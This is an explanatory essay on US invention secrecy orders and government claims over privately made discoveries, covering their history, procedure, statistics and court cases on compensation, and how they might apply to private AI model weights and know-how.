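# Secrecy orders and born-secret rules as government claims over private discoveries

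## What a government can claim over a private discovery

In the United States, secrecy orders and the born-secret rule let the federal government restrict information that private people discovered without its help. Secrecy orders come from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets certain agencies keep an invention described in a patent application from becoming public. The born-secret rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons design is secret as soon as anyone works it out, even someone who has never dealt with the government. Both laws took shape in the early Cold War. The question of what a government can claim over a private discovery now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems with military uses, which private companies build largely with their own money.

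The question is what a government may demand when a company finds something powerful by its own work. "Control" is too loose a word for the answer. It covers at least five separate demands, and a law that grants one of them may grant none of the others:

- **To be told:** the holder must report the discovery or let officials inspect it.
- **To silence:** the holder may not describe it to other people.
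- **To stop:** the holder may not use it, or may not sell, export or otherwise pass it on.
- **To use:** the government may put the discovery to work for its own purposes, or make the holder do so on its behalf.
- **To own:** title passes to the government, which then decides who else may have it.

A hypothetical case shows how a government's possible claims over a private discovery differ. Larkfield, a small company, pays for its own research and finds a way to locate submerged submarines in commercial satellite images. Congress could require only that Larkfield file a description of the method with the Navy. The Navy would then know how the method works, but Larkfield could still publish, sell or use it. Congress could instead forbid everyone to describe methods of finding submarines from space. That law would bind Larkfield even if no official had heard of the company, but Larkfield could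 still search for submarines in private. A ban on searching would stop Larkfield from using its method but not from explaining it publicly.

The Navy might also want the results without caring how Larkfield gets them. If a statute allowed it, the Navy could require the company to process its images at a fair price, learn nothing about the method, and leave Larkfield its title and its other customers. Or the government could take title to Larkfield's patent, pay for it, and immediately license it back, so that Larkfield could operate as before but would no longer own the invention.

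Laws often combine several of these claims. Software makes one of the distinctions between them less clear, because giving someone a program can also tell them what is in it. A rule against distributing the program may therefore restrict speech too.

### Where ordinary classification ends

Most American government secrets are classified under an executive order rather than either of the two statutes. Presidents set up and revise this system themselves, and its levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. President Obama issued the present version, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, still described that order as the source of the rules (*Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*).

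The order sets four conditions for classifying information. First, an official with classification authority must make the decision. Second, the information must fall within a listed category. Third, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Fourth, the United States government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or have it under its control. Larkfield's method would meet the second condition, since the categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and very likely the third. It fails the fourth because it belongs to Larkfield rather than the government. The order's definition of "information" includes the same limit, so knowledge that fails the fourth condition is not "information" under the order.

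Carter (1978) had stated this more directly in *Executive Order 12065*, which barred officials from classifying a product of non-government research and development "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in the product." The only exception was work that incorporated or revealed classified information to which the developer already had access. If the Navy had once shown Larkfield's engineers secret sonar data, and their method had revealed those data, the rule would not have protected them.

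The extent of the Carter rule's protection depended on what counted as a "proprietary interest". The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), complained that the phrase suggested something less than full title and that nobody had settled how much less. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission had raised a similar question with Congress in 1951, asking whether a non-exclusive right under a government contract would be enough to count as a "property interest" under the Invention Secrecy Act. The committee still had no answer in 1980. If a minor contractual right is enough, a modest research grant could allow the government to classify a private idea.

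*Executive Order 12356* revoked Carter's *Executive Order 12065* in April 1982. The Obama order has no sentence like Carter's on non-government research, but it keeps his narrower protection for basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". For everything else, a private discoverer must rely on the order's wording on ownership, production and control, and the order does not define control.

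For a company with no government contract, grant or licence, the change probably makes little difference. A company that does some of its work for the Department of Defense is less secure, because it produces that part for the government. Under Obama's order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order's own penalties likewise apply only to officials, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees.

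Congress made two exceptions to this starting point, the patent secrecy law and the Atomic Energy Act. Carter's rule on private research ended with a sentence saying that it did not affect the patent secrecy law. Both presidents' orders also leave restricted data to the Atomic Energy Act, which defines it as information on nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material. An inventor not covered by the ordinary classification system may therefore still be subject to one of the statutes.

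### Silence and the First Amendment

A claim to silence someone raises the constitutional problem of prior restraint, which the other claims mostly avoid. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. The Supreme Court's definition in a 1993 case, cited in Kennedy's *Prior Restraints on Speech* (2022), covers orders by administrators as well as judges, with court injunctions against speaking as the classic example. American hostility to such orders goes back to the English licensing system, under which printers needed permission to publish.

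*The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, part of the legal publisher Justia's annotated Constitution, explains that the Supreme Court applies a "heavy presumption" against the validity of any prior restraint, which the government has to justify. In the best-known test, in 1971, the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, despite their sensitivity, according to the Free Speech Center. Those were the government's own documents, and a government that wants to stop a company from disclosing its own research has, if anything, a weaker connection to the information.

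Still, the presumption can be overcome, and officials keep trying because an order before publication protects secrecy far better than a prosecution afterward. Punishment may deter the next speaker, but it cannot make a published method secret again.

### Regulating without pay and taking with pay

The other claims run mainly into the Fifth Amendment, which says that the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. Lawyers call such an appropriation a taking. Whether the government has to pay depends largely on which of two powers it is exercising. Under eminent domain, it takes property because the public needs it. Under the police power, it restricts what owners do with their property because their use would harm the public. Justia's *When Property is Taken* quotes this distinction and then spends many pages on cases that strain it. (Strictly, the general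 police power belongs to the states. Congress regulates under listed powers, such as its power over interstate commerce, but the same question about payment arises.)

During the Second World War, the federal government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that the miners would go to other work. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking because the government had neither occupied and used the mine nor forced its sale, according to Justia, so the mine's owner received nothing for its lost profits. By contrast, the government had to pay when it seized a laundry plant and ran it for the duration of the war, even though it did not take permanent ownership. The Court held that the payment must cover the customers the laundry lost while it was out of business, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023).

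Eminent domain applies to more than land and buildings. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted an 1881 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that the government must pay to use a patented invention, just as it must pay to use land it has granted to a private buyer. The Court reasoned that only the government can properly use some inventions, such as explosive shells, so their inventors would earn nothing if it could use them without paying.

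Trade secrets also count as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that pesticide makers had submitted to the government to register their products. The Court held that where a statute had promised confidentiality, the government would destroy the secret's value by disclosing it, and this would be a taking. Congress changed the terms in 1978, and companies that chose to submit data under the new terms could no longer expect the old protection. A government can therefore learn a company's secret without taking property, and become liable only for what it does with the secret afterwards.

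The Congressional Research Service notes that the government generally exercises eminent domain under a statute, so a president who wanted Larkfield's method would normally need authority from an act of Congress, as well as having to pay. The usual price is fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If the government takes property without starting formal proceedings, the owner can sue, normally in the Court of Federal Claims. That court awards money and generally does not order the government to stop, so an owner who wins there may be paid but not get the property back.

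The line between regulation and taking is unclear. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law against mining coal beneath houses, holding that regulation that "goes too far" is a taking. In 1987 it upheld a very similar law, finding that it served important public interests. Outside the extreme cases, courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A ban on selling goods already in stock can survive that test. Justia describes a dealer who lost the right to sell artifacts made from eagle feathers and received no compensation, partly because he still possessed them and could charge people to look at them.

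These cases suggest a rough ranking of the five claims by their cost to the government. A duty to report costs little, because the Court has treated simple permit and recording requirements as not being takings. The government often won't have to compensate an owner it orders to stop, especially in wartime, though an owner left with nothing of value has a better case. It normally has to pay when it uses a discovery or takes ownership of it.

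Secrecy orders are harder to classify as either police power or eminent domain. An order not to disclose an invention prevents a public harm, which resembles a use of the police power, but it can also stop the inventor from selling to anyone who would need to hear about the invention before buying it. The House Committee on Government Operations asked whether Congress had given the government "eminent domain or police powers over all the ideas within its jurisdiction", and said that the issue still needed resolving.

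### The parts of an AI capability

Larkfield had a single method that a government could claim, whereas an AI company's capability has several parts, which may be in different places and belong to different people.

| Part | What it is | What it lacks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, stored as files | The code and chips needed to run the model |
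| Code | The software that trains the model and runs it | The weights, or the costly training run that produces them |
| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods for training better models, or training them more cheaply | A working model, until someone spends the computing power and data to train one |
| Computing hardware | Specialised chips and the data centres that house them | Anything worth running |
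| Staff know-how | What researchers and engineers have learned by doing the work, much of it unwritten | The machines and files the staff work with |

A government that claims one part does not necessarily gain the rest. If it forbids staff to discuss a training method, the weights stay on the company's servers and the company can still sell access to the model. A government that obtained the weights and the code could run the current model if it had enough chips, but it might struggle to build the next one. Seizing a data centre would resemble seizing the laundry, except that the building may belong to a cloud provider that rents computing power to many customers. In that case, the AI company would not be the only owner with a claim to payment.

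Weights and code also differ from a laundry in that a government can copy them. The government would gain full use of the model, while the company would keep its own copy and could carry on trading. The company would lose exclusivity, and *Monsanto* suggests that courts can treat the loss of a secret as a loss of property even when its owner still knows it. Property law handles know-how worst, because the government can buy a company's files and condemn its buildings, but the engineers who have the know-how are not property and can resign.

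## How a secrecy order on a patent application works

The government can issue a secrecy order only after someone has applied for a patent. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor must describe it well enough for others to use it once that right ends. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) keeps a new application confidential and normally publishes it 18 months after filing. The government usually issues a secrecy order during those 18 months, before the public has seen the description.

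This process applies only to inventors who seek a US patent, because only they have to disclose their inventions (Locke 2019). If Larkfield, the hypothetical company that finds submarines in satellite images, kept its method as a trade secret or published it, the Invention Secrecy Act would not apply, but Larkfield would have no patent. The House Committee on Government Operations thought it unfair that private inventors had to choose between going public without protection and applying for a patent at the risk of "Government confiscation of their ideas".

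### From wartime measure to permanent law

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in October 1917. The Commissioner of Patents could order an invention kept secret and withhold the patent if publication might help the enemy, but only in wartime. In July 1940, while the United States was still at peace, Congress removed the wartime restriction and let the Commissioner withhold patents for as long as he thought the national interest required.

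A planning paper from February 1941, which the House Committee on Government Operations found in the armed services' files, listed three ways around the 1940 law. Before an order arrived, an inventor could apply for a patent abroad, send a description abroad, or publish one at home. That August, Congress dealt with the first by requiring a licence for foreign patent applications, and it added criminal penalties for breaking an order. The present act still doesn't stop an inventor from publishing before the government issues an order.

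A 1942 law extended the power until the end of the war. The war did not formally end until several years after the fighting stopped, so the power remained in force, but peace treaties with Germany and Japan would have ended it. In October 1949, three weeks after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the armed services' patent board reported that a permanent law had "urgent" priority. A Defense Department patent adviser told Congress in 1951 that "the inventions with which you fight the next war are made during peacetime". Representative Edwin Willis supported the bill but pointed out that it would cover much more than weapons. He recalled that during the war officials had treated a new paint for ships as a defence secret because it let them stay at sea much longer.

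The House passed the bill without debate and the Senate without a recorded vote. Truman signed it on February 1, 1952, although its name still includes the year 1951. Later that year Congress moved it into the patent code, as sections 181 to 188 of title 35. In 1980 the committee complained that Congress had never stated a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime. The complaint is slightly harsh, since the 1951 House report repeated the point about the next war, but it added little else.

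### From filing to order

USPTO staff screen every application on receipt for material that might affect national security, according to *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for patent examiners. In 1980 an official told Congress that the screeners worked from lists of sensitive technologies supplied by the defense agencies, which can call for a secrecy order. In fiscal year 1979 the screeners referred 4,829 of 107,409 applications. These referrals led to 243 orders, 200 of them on applications that had arrived already marked as classified.

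Suppose Larkfield applies for a patent. Its application has no markings, so the Commissioner of Patents first decides whether publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If so, the Commissioner must let the defense agencies inspect the application. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* (section 181) names the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and lets the president designate more agencies. Congress has since abolished the commission, and its functions passed to other bodies. President Eisenhower added the Department of Justice in 1953, and the Department of Homeland Security joined the list in 2003.

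Everyone who reads the application must sign a dated acknowledgement. A patent lawyer explained at the 1951 hearing that the review breaks the Patent Office's usual rule of confidentiality, so there should be a record of who has seen the file. Willis found it odd to protect a secret by showing it to more people.

The agency makes the second decision. If its head concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security" and notifies the Commissioner, the Commissioner "shall" order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. The USPTO can decline to refer an application, but it cannot refuse an order that an agency requests. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that the agency's opinion was final and that the Defense Department had delegated the task of forming it far down the ranks. Section 181 also sets a looser test than ordinary classification does,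 because it requires only an opinion, not damage that can be described.

While the order is in force, examiners with security clearances continue to examine the application in a secure location. The USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* explains that if they find the invention patentable, they send the applicant a notice of allowability, and the application is then suspended until the order ends. If they reject it, the applicant must file a complete appeal to keep the application pending, but the appeal board will not normally hear the case until the order ends.

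An agency can go further and ask the Commissioner to seal the application if it can show that even examining it might jeopardise the national interest. The practice dates from the Second World War, when the Patent Office called it "Super Secrecy". Military contractors wanted it in the permanent law because the armed services sometimes forbade them to file applications on highly secret work, and without a filing date they risked losing their rights. Sealing is rare. In 1980 the Defense Department had two applications under seal, both Air Force cases, and generally only two people saw such a file. Sealing also keeps the applicant from claiming compensation while the order is in force, because that right begins with the notice of allowability, which nobody can issue for an application that nobody may examine.

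### Inventions with and without a government interest

Larkfield's application went through the procedure for inventions in which the government has no property interest. The armed services' patent board called people who filed such applications "John Does", and a secrecy order on one of their inventions is called a John Doe order. Section 181 sets a different procedure for the government's own inventions.

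| | Government has a property interest | Government has no property interest |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the concern | The agency that holds the interest | The Commissioner, after screening |
| Who can call for an order | The head of that agency, whether or not it is a defense agency | The head of a defense agency |
| Test for an order | Disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security | Disclosure "would be" detrimental to national security |

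The difference in wording makes sense if the government is deciding what to do with its own property. An owner may keep a secret out of caution, but the government should need a firmer reason to silence a stranger. The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. The 1951 House report explained that a "property interest" could be less than full ownership, such as one joint inventor's share of an invention. If Larkfield developed its method with a Navy scientist whose rights belonged to the Navy, the Navy could obtain an order under the easier test.

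Officials have also blurred the distinction in practice. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the Patent Office was sending applications to the defense agencies even when a civilian body such as the National Science Foundation held the interest and, in the committee's reading, had the sole right to request an order. Current regulations rule out circulation only when a defense agency holds the interest. The regulation on issuing orders also departs from the statute's two tests, because it mentions only defense agencies and uses only the stricter phrase, "would be detrimental".

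### What the order forbids

The USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes three types of order. Type I covers unclassified technology with a military or space application. It is meant to allow the widest use of the information short of unlawful export, and it lists countries where the applicant may seek a patent. Type II is for companies that have a security agreement with the Department of Defense and can handle the invention like any other classified material. Type III is the general order, for cases that the first two do not fit. It forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, though a standard permit often relaxes this. A company with no security agreement, like Larkfield, could receive only a Type I order or the stricter Type III.

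Each of these orders covers the invention as well as the application. The applicant may not reveal the invention, or unpublished details of it, to anyone who did not already know of it. This includes the applicant's own employees, unless the order allows it. The order also covers any other patent application that contains a significant part of the same material.

An inventor may have talked freely about the invention for months before the secrecy order arrived. If the inventor has told US citizens in the United States, the inventor must promptly warn them about the order and the penalties. If the inventor has told a foreign national or someone abroad, the inventor must not mention the order to that person and must report the disclosure to the USPTO. Presumably officials do not want to alert foreigners to the value of what they have heard.

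The warning matters because the criminal offence depends on knowledge. Section 186, which the USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses* reproduces, applies to anyone who knows of the order and wilfully publishes or discloses the invention without authorisation. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. A colleague who has received the warning is therefore bound, but a rival who independently makes the same discovery without knowing of the order is free to publish it. The born-secret rule, by contrast, does not depend on notice to a particular person. As of 1980 the government had never prosecuted anyone under section 186.

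Violating the order also carries a civil penalty. If the inventor or someone with a related legal interest breaks it, the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned from the time of the violation, and the inventor then loses every claim against the government based on the invention. This may be the more serious threat to an inventor who hopes for compensation.

An applicant who needs to disclose the invention to someone can petition for a permit. The petition must explain the purpose of the disclosure and describe any security clearance the recipient is known to hold. Organisations that must routinely share such material can ask for a general permit, which normally requires recipients to be cleared for the most highly classified material involved. These rules suit a defence contractor, whose partners are likely to be cleared already, much better than they suit an independent inventor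 looking for an investor.

### Filing abroad

Section 184 requires a licence to seek a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since the US filing. Without this requirement, an inventor could avoid a secrecy order by patenting the invention in a country that would publish it. An application filed at the USPTO automatically counts as a request for the licence.

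The six-month wait gives the government time to finish its review. If the government takes no action in that time, the applicant may file abroad without a licence, though a later secrecy order can still prohibit this. Someone who files abroad without a required licence can lose the right to a US patent and, if the violation was wilful, faces the same criminal penalties as someone who breaks a secrecy order. If the violation was an honest mistake and the invention was not sensitive, the USPTO can grant a licence retroactively.

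The licence requirement is the only part of the act that affects an inventor who has never applied for a US patent. If Larkfield wanted only a Canadian patent, it would still need a licence and would have to send the USPTO a copy of the material.

Once an order is in force, the applicant can file abroad only with permission from the USPTO and the agency that requested the order. The USPTO lists 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The European Patent Office has no such agreement, so an applicant must file separately in each of its member countries on the list.

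### How an order ends, or fails to

A secrecy order lasts one year. The Commissioner must renew it for another year each time the agency reports an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. The act sets no limit on the number of renewals.

The annual renewal requirement did not operate for most of the act's first three decades. Under Section 181, an order in force during a national emergency declared by the president continues until six months after the emergency ends. Truman had declared one in December 1950, during the Korean War, and Congress added the clause with that emergency in mind. At the 1951 hearing, the Navy's witness asked Congress not to require annual review. He calculated that with 3,000 orders in force, engineers who already had other work would have to re-examine ten applications every working day. A witness for the patent lawyers replied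 that secrecy orders in peacetime were "a drastic thing" and needed a definite limit. Congress included the limit, but the emergency clause suspended it. Truman's emergency remained in force until the National Emergencies Act ended it in September 1978, and the orders it had extended became subject to annual renewal in March 1979.

The emergency clause is still in the statute, as is a similar wartime clause that keeps orders in force for a year after hostilities end. Read literally, the emergency clause would again suspend annual review during any declared emergency, but officials do not seem to read it that way. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, yet the House Committee on Government Operations described orders as subject to yearly renewal throughout 1980. The USPTO's current manual also describes one-year orders and renewals, with no mention of emergencies.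 A future government could still try to rely on the clause to suspend review.

An applicant who wants to end an order sooner can contact the agency informally, and may succeed by deleting the sensitive passages if the application still describes the invention adequately without them. Otherwise the applicant must petition the Commissioner to rescind the order, for example by showing that someone has already published the invention. If the Commissioner refuses, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Section 181 does not mention the petition to the Commissioner. Congress had removed a similar step from the 1951 bill, and the committee criticised the Patent Office for restoring it by regulation.

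Neither the statute nor the regulation on appeals sets a standard for the Secretary to apply, and past appeals have not supplied one. Three appeals reached the Department of Commerce between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the government rescinded the order before the Secretary could rule. The three applicants got what they wanted, but later applicants had no ruling to use, and the agencies never had to defend an order before a senior official outside their own ranks.

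Rene Tegtmeyer, then the assistant commissioner for patents, testified in 1980 that a secrecy order remains in effect until the government rescinds it or it lapses, even if the applicant abandons the application. The Patent Office pointed out that inventors sometimes abandon one application but continue with another on the same invention. The committee accepted that an order should survive in that case, but not when the inventor has given up on a patent altogether. It also noticed an inconsistency between the Patent Office's view that an abandoned application still contained something to keep secret and the defense agencies' argument, when inventors asked for compensation, that nothing of recognisable value existed until examiners had found the invention patentable.

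The act's wording supports both sides. Section 181 directs the Commissioner to order that "the invention" be kept secret, which favours the USPTO. But section 186 punishes disclosure during the period when an invention has been ordered secret "and the grant of a patent thereon withheld", and it is hard to see how the government can withhold a patent that nobody is still seeking. The USPTO's manual still ties orders to the subject matter, so it is safer for an inventor to assume that withdrawing an application will not lift an order.

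### How much control an order gives

A secrecy order mainly asserts one of the five claims a government can make, the claim to silence. The claim to be told is weaker, because the government learns only what the applicant chose to file. It can show that description to its experts, but the 1951 act does not require the inventor to deliver a prototype, demonstrate the invention or teach anyone to use it. The act also dropped the 1917 law's condition that inventors offer the invention to the government if they wanted to be paid.

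A secrecy order does not transfer ownership of the invention. The USPTO warns that an order does not indicate that the government has adopted the invention or plans to, or that the invention is valuable. The government may still use it, and Section 183 of the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* lets the applicant seek compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use that results from the disclosure. Section 187 exempts officials acting within their authority, and people acting on their written instructions, from the act's prohibitions, so an agency could give the description to a manufacturer without breaking the order. In 1980, however, the regulations required agency reviewers to promise to use what they read only to administer the act, so any decision to build the invention was supposed to be separate from the decision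 to keep it secret.

The statute's text suggests that a secrecy order does not stop inventors from using their own inventions. Section 186 forbids publishing or disclosing them, but not making or using them. Wartime practice under the 1940 law was consistent with this. In December 1943 an official of the Petroleum Administration for War wrote that companies were using many inventions under secrecy orders through licences, and that the owners were presumably collecting royalties. He worried that the orders were too generous to the owners, since the term of a patent would not begin until the order ended. Later, the Michigan company Conductron made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft while its patent application was under an order.

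An inventor under a secrecy order can practise the invention only in ways that do not reveal it. Conductron believed that its tiles had commercial uses, but it told the Air Force in 1970 that it could not inform most engineers in government and industry that such a material existed. (The tiles themselves were classified at the time, so the secrecy order was not the only obstacle.) Some inventions are much harder than others to work out from the product. The Navy's patent counsel testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the secret ship paint and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time, whereas a patent application for the paint would tell "the complete story". Selling a product that buyers can easily take apart, however, may amount to disclosure.

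Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, took a broader view in 1980. He told the committee that the essential issue was when the government could stop private holders from spreading defence information, "preventing them from using it or exploiting it for their own private purposes", rather than how it could obtain title. This is often an accurate description of what an order can do to a business, but it goes too far as a reading of section 186, which contains no ban on use.

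Larkfield could therefore probably continue to search for submarines with the engineers who already knew the method. Under a Type III order, it could not explain the work to a new engineer without a permit. Selling the results would be risky even if the method stayed hidden, because the order also protects "material information" about the invention. A customer who received the position of a submerged submarine might learn that commercial satellite images can reveal one.

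## What secrecy orders have done to inventors and invention

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to *Invention Secrecy Activity* by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that obtains the Patent Office's figures under the Freedom of Information Act. The House Committee on Government Operations reported earlier totals of 3,435 in the summer of 1951, 6,149 at the end of 1958 and about 3,500 in 1980. The total rose to 5,909 in 1993, fell below 5,000 in the mid-2000s and has since passed its 1958 level. The patent lawyer Steve Hansen (2026) gave a newer figure of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks*.

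| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Rescinded | John Doe orders among the new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,445 | 139 | 21 | 21 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

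New orders are rare. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so the 132 orders of 2017 affected roughly one in 4,500. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* reports a court filing in which the examiners' union put the number of new orders at about 50 a year. The union wanted to show that security work was a minor part of the office's business, and its figure is too low for almost every year in the table. The union also said that 25 examiners screen the applications, spending little more than two minutes on each. In the Second World War, the government made about one application in 25 secret, according to economist Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022).

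The Federation of American Scientists reported that John Doe orders made up 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 and about half of those in 2018, a much larger share than in 2013 (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The large increase in orders in 2024 seems to have come from the government's own work and its contractors'. The Navy asked for 168 orders that year, up from 55, and Type II orders, which go to companies already cleared for classified work, rose from 8 to 103. The Patent Office counted no John Doe orders in 2024, though Hansen gives 18 for 2025.

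The total keeps growing because agencies lift few orders. From 2020 to 2024 the Patent Office issued 674 and rescinded 81. More than 4,000 of the orders in force in 2018 must have dated from before 2005, since Gross counts 1,171 new ones between 2005 and 2015 and the table adds 338 for the next three years. The Patent Office told the Federation of American Scientists that it had no record of a patent on any invention released from secrecy in 2018. That may mean little, since a patent can take more than a year to issue after an order ends.

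### An order that outlasted its reason

Conductron, the maker of the radar-absorbing aircraft tiles, received its secrecy order in November 1963. The Air Force had also classified the tiles, apparently because laboratory analysis could have revealed how they weakened a radar signal. As a result, by June 1970 the company was holding 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, which only a high-temperature blast furnace could destroy. The Air Force expected to spend about $650,000 disposing of the scrap at all its locations. Some of the molten metal would have stuck to the furnace walls and kept its electrical properties, so the furnace would have become classified too.

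The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. The patent issued in February 1976 and went to McDonnell Douglas, which had since bought Conductron. Conductron had told the Air Force that the material would be ideal for antenna design and for anechoic chambers, test rooms lined to absorb radio waves.

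The committee's account mentions no reason for the gap, though the application may have revealed more than the finished product did, as with the Navy's ship paint. President Truman's emergency was still in force, so nobody had to justify the order each year.

### Who has been paid

In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court explained that Congress meant the right to compensation under section 183 to protect inventors and to encourage inventions with military uses.

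An inventor can claim compensation in two ways, as the Federal Circuit explained in *Hornback v. United States* (2010). Once the Patent Office says it would grant the patent if not for the secrecy order, the inventor can apply to the agency that requested the order, and can sue if the award seems too small. The inventor can also wait until the patent issues and sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims. Only the first route is available while an order remains in force.

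Few people had used either route by 1980. The Defense Department told the House committee that it had received 29 administrative claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders the armed services' patent board had requested. It had denied ten, settled three before litigation and settled five during it. One led to a private relief bill in Congress, five were in court, and five were still pending. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Agencies could demand almost as much evidence as they would get in a lawsuit, and they had little reason to settle. The low number of claims might instead mean that orders seldom do much harm, since most fall on contractors who can still sell to the government.

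The largest payments went to big companies with radar inventions. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) filed an application that was under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945, and the patent issued in 1957. In 1961 the military departments paid ITT $1 million for past claims and agreed to a licence costing up to $300,000 a year for five years and up to $200,000 a year for the next seven. General Electric's application was secret during the same years. In 1977 the government paid the company $400,000 for past use and $875,000 for a permanent licence.

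Neither settlement is a good measure of the damage caused by secrecy, because both also covered wartime use, infringement after the patent had issued, and use in foreign aid programmes. The Army's lawyers told the committee that damage from secrecy was often a small part of such settlements. The Farrand Optical Company's award of more than $650,000 also concerned use. At the government's request, Farrand had given its engineering information on a gun sight to a second manufacturer, which then sold the sights to the Air Force. An appeals panel reversed the judgment in 1962 because it thought the company had sued in the wrong court, as Dignan explained in a case note. The full appeals court later divided equally, which restored the trial court's jurisdiction.

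When the government did not use an invention, the defense agencies had an argument for paying nothing. If the government was the only possible buyer and did not want the invention, the inventor had no market to lose. By that reasoning, any claim of damage was speculative, and the secrecy order could not have caused a loss by itself.

The argument has some force for a weapon that the inventor could not legally sell to anyone else. It is weaker when the agency decides for itself that no other market exists, because the order prevents the inventor from looking for one. Suppose the Navy had no use for Larkfield's submarine-finding method but got a secrecy order on it anyway. The Navy could say that Larkfield had lost nothing, but an allied navy or an insurer of undersea cables might have paid for the method.

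### What the courts have asked inventors to prove

Later rulings have mostly favoured the government, because judges require proof of actual damage. James Constant, a radar engineer, designed a radar system that identified railway wagons, buses or shipping containers by reading coded metal labels on them. He applied for a patent in September 1969 and received a secrecy order the following May. Five days later he petitioned against it, asking how a device for reading labels off boxcars could be used against the national interest. The Patent Office took almost 11 months to refuse his petition. He also waited five months for a permit to describe the invention to his lawyers. The government rescinded the order in August 1971, after he appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

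The government argued that Constant could not claim at all, since the order had not delayed his patent. In 1980 the court rejected this argument and let him try to prove his losses, but two years later the U.S. Court of Claims dismissed the case in *Constant v. United States*. Constant had been the only witness at the trial. Two banks had refused him loans without mentioning the order, and no customer had offered him a contract. The American railway association had returned his proposal, citing the secrecy order. But the court found that the railways were not a real market for him, because they had already committed to a rival optical system. In a July 1971 sample, 92 percent of freight cars carried the rival's labels.

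James Linick sold two patents on guided munitions to the Swedish company Bofors for $2 million in 1995. In 2002 the Army had an improved version of his technology made secret, and he later claimed $2.5 million. An Army patent lawyer testified that the Army had no interest in developing the inventions but wanted them kept secret in case they fell into the wrong hands. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Linick v. USA* (2012) records that the Army took almost three years to give his claim a substantive answer, which was a refusal.

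The court also refused to award Linick damages. Between 1997 and the secrecy order, he had approached the Army and several defence companies in the United States and Germany, and none had shown serious interest. The court compared him with an earlier claimant who had shown that he had a "bright idea" but not a "valuable idea". It also noted that a secrecy order does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

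These results are defensible on their facts, since both men had approached customers and found no buyers. But the standard is hard on an inventor who receives an order before he or she has had time to find customers. The best evidence of loss is a customer who wanted the invention, and the order forbids the inventor to describe it to new customers. An inventor would have a much stronger case if he or she had signed contracts, or had applied for permits to approach named buyers and been refused.

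The Air Force had Alton Hornback's missile guidance system placed under a secrecy order from August 1987 until April 1999. Hornback argued that the order was a taking of his property. A trial court rejected that argument because section 183 of the Invention Secrecy Act is an inventor's only remedy for damage caused by a secrecy order. It also found that he had not produced enough evidence of damage. The Federal Circuit's *Alton B. Hornback, Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee* (1994) adopted the trial court's reasoning on the taking argument in a short opinion. The court held only that inventors must claim under the statute, which leaves largely unanswered the constitutional question of whether a secrecy order takes property.

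Hornback sued again after his patent issued in 2000, this time over the government's use of the invention. In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that section 183 does not cover use after a patent has issued. Those claims fall under a different statute, and only the Court of Federal Claims can hear them, but Hornback had sued in another court. An earlier judgment barred his claims for use before July 2000.

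Honeywell did better the same year, when the Federal Circuit held that the company had standing to claim under the act, according to the law firm Finnegan's *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010). But the court told the lower court to decide whether the government's use of an invention must result from the disclosure in the secret application, and whether it had in this case. If it must, the government could owe an inventor nothing for using an invention when it obtained the same technology another way.

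### The untested First Amendment question

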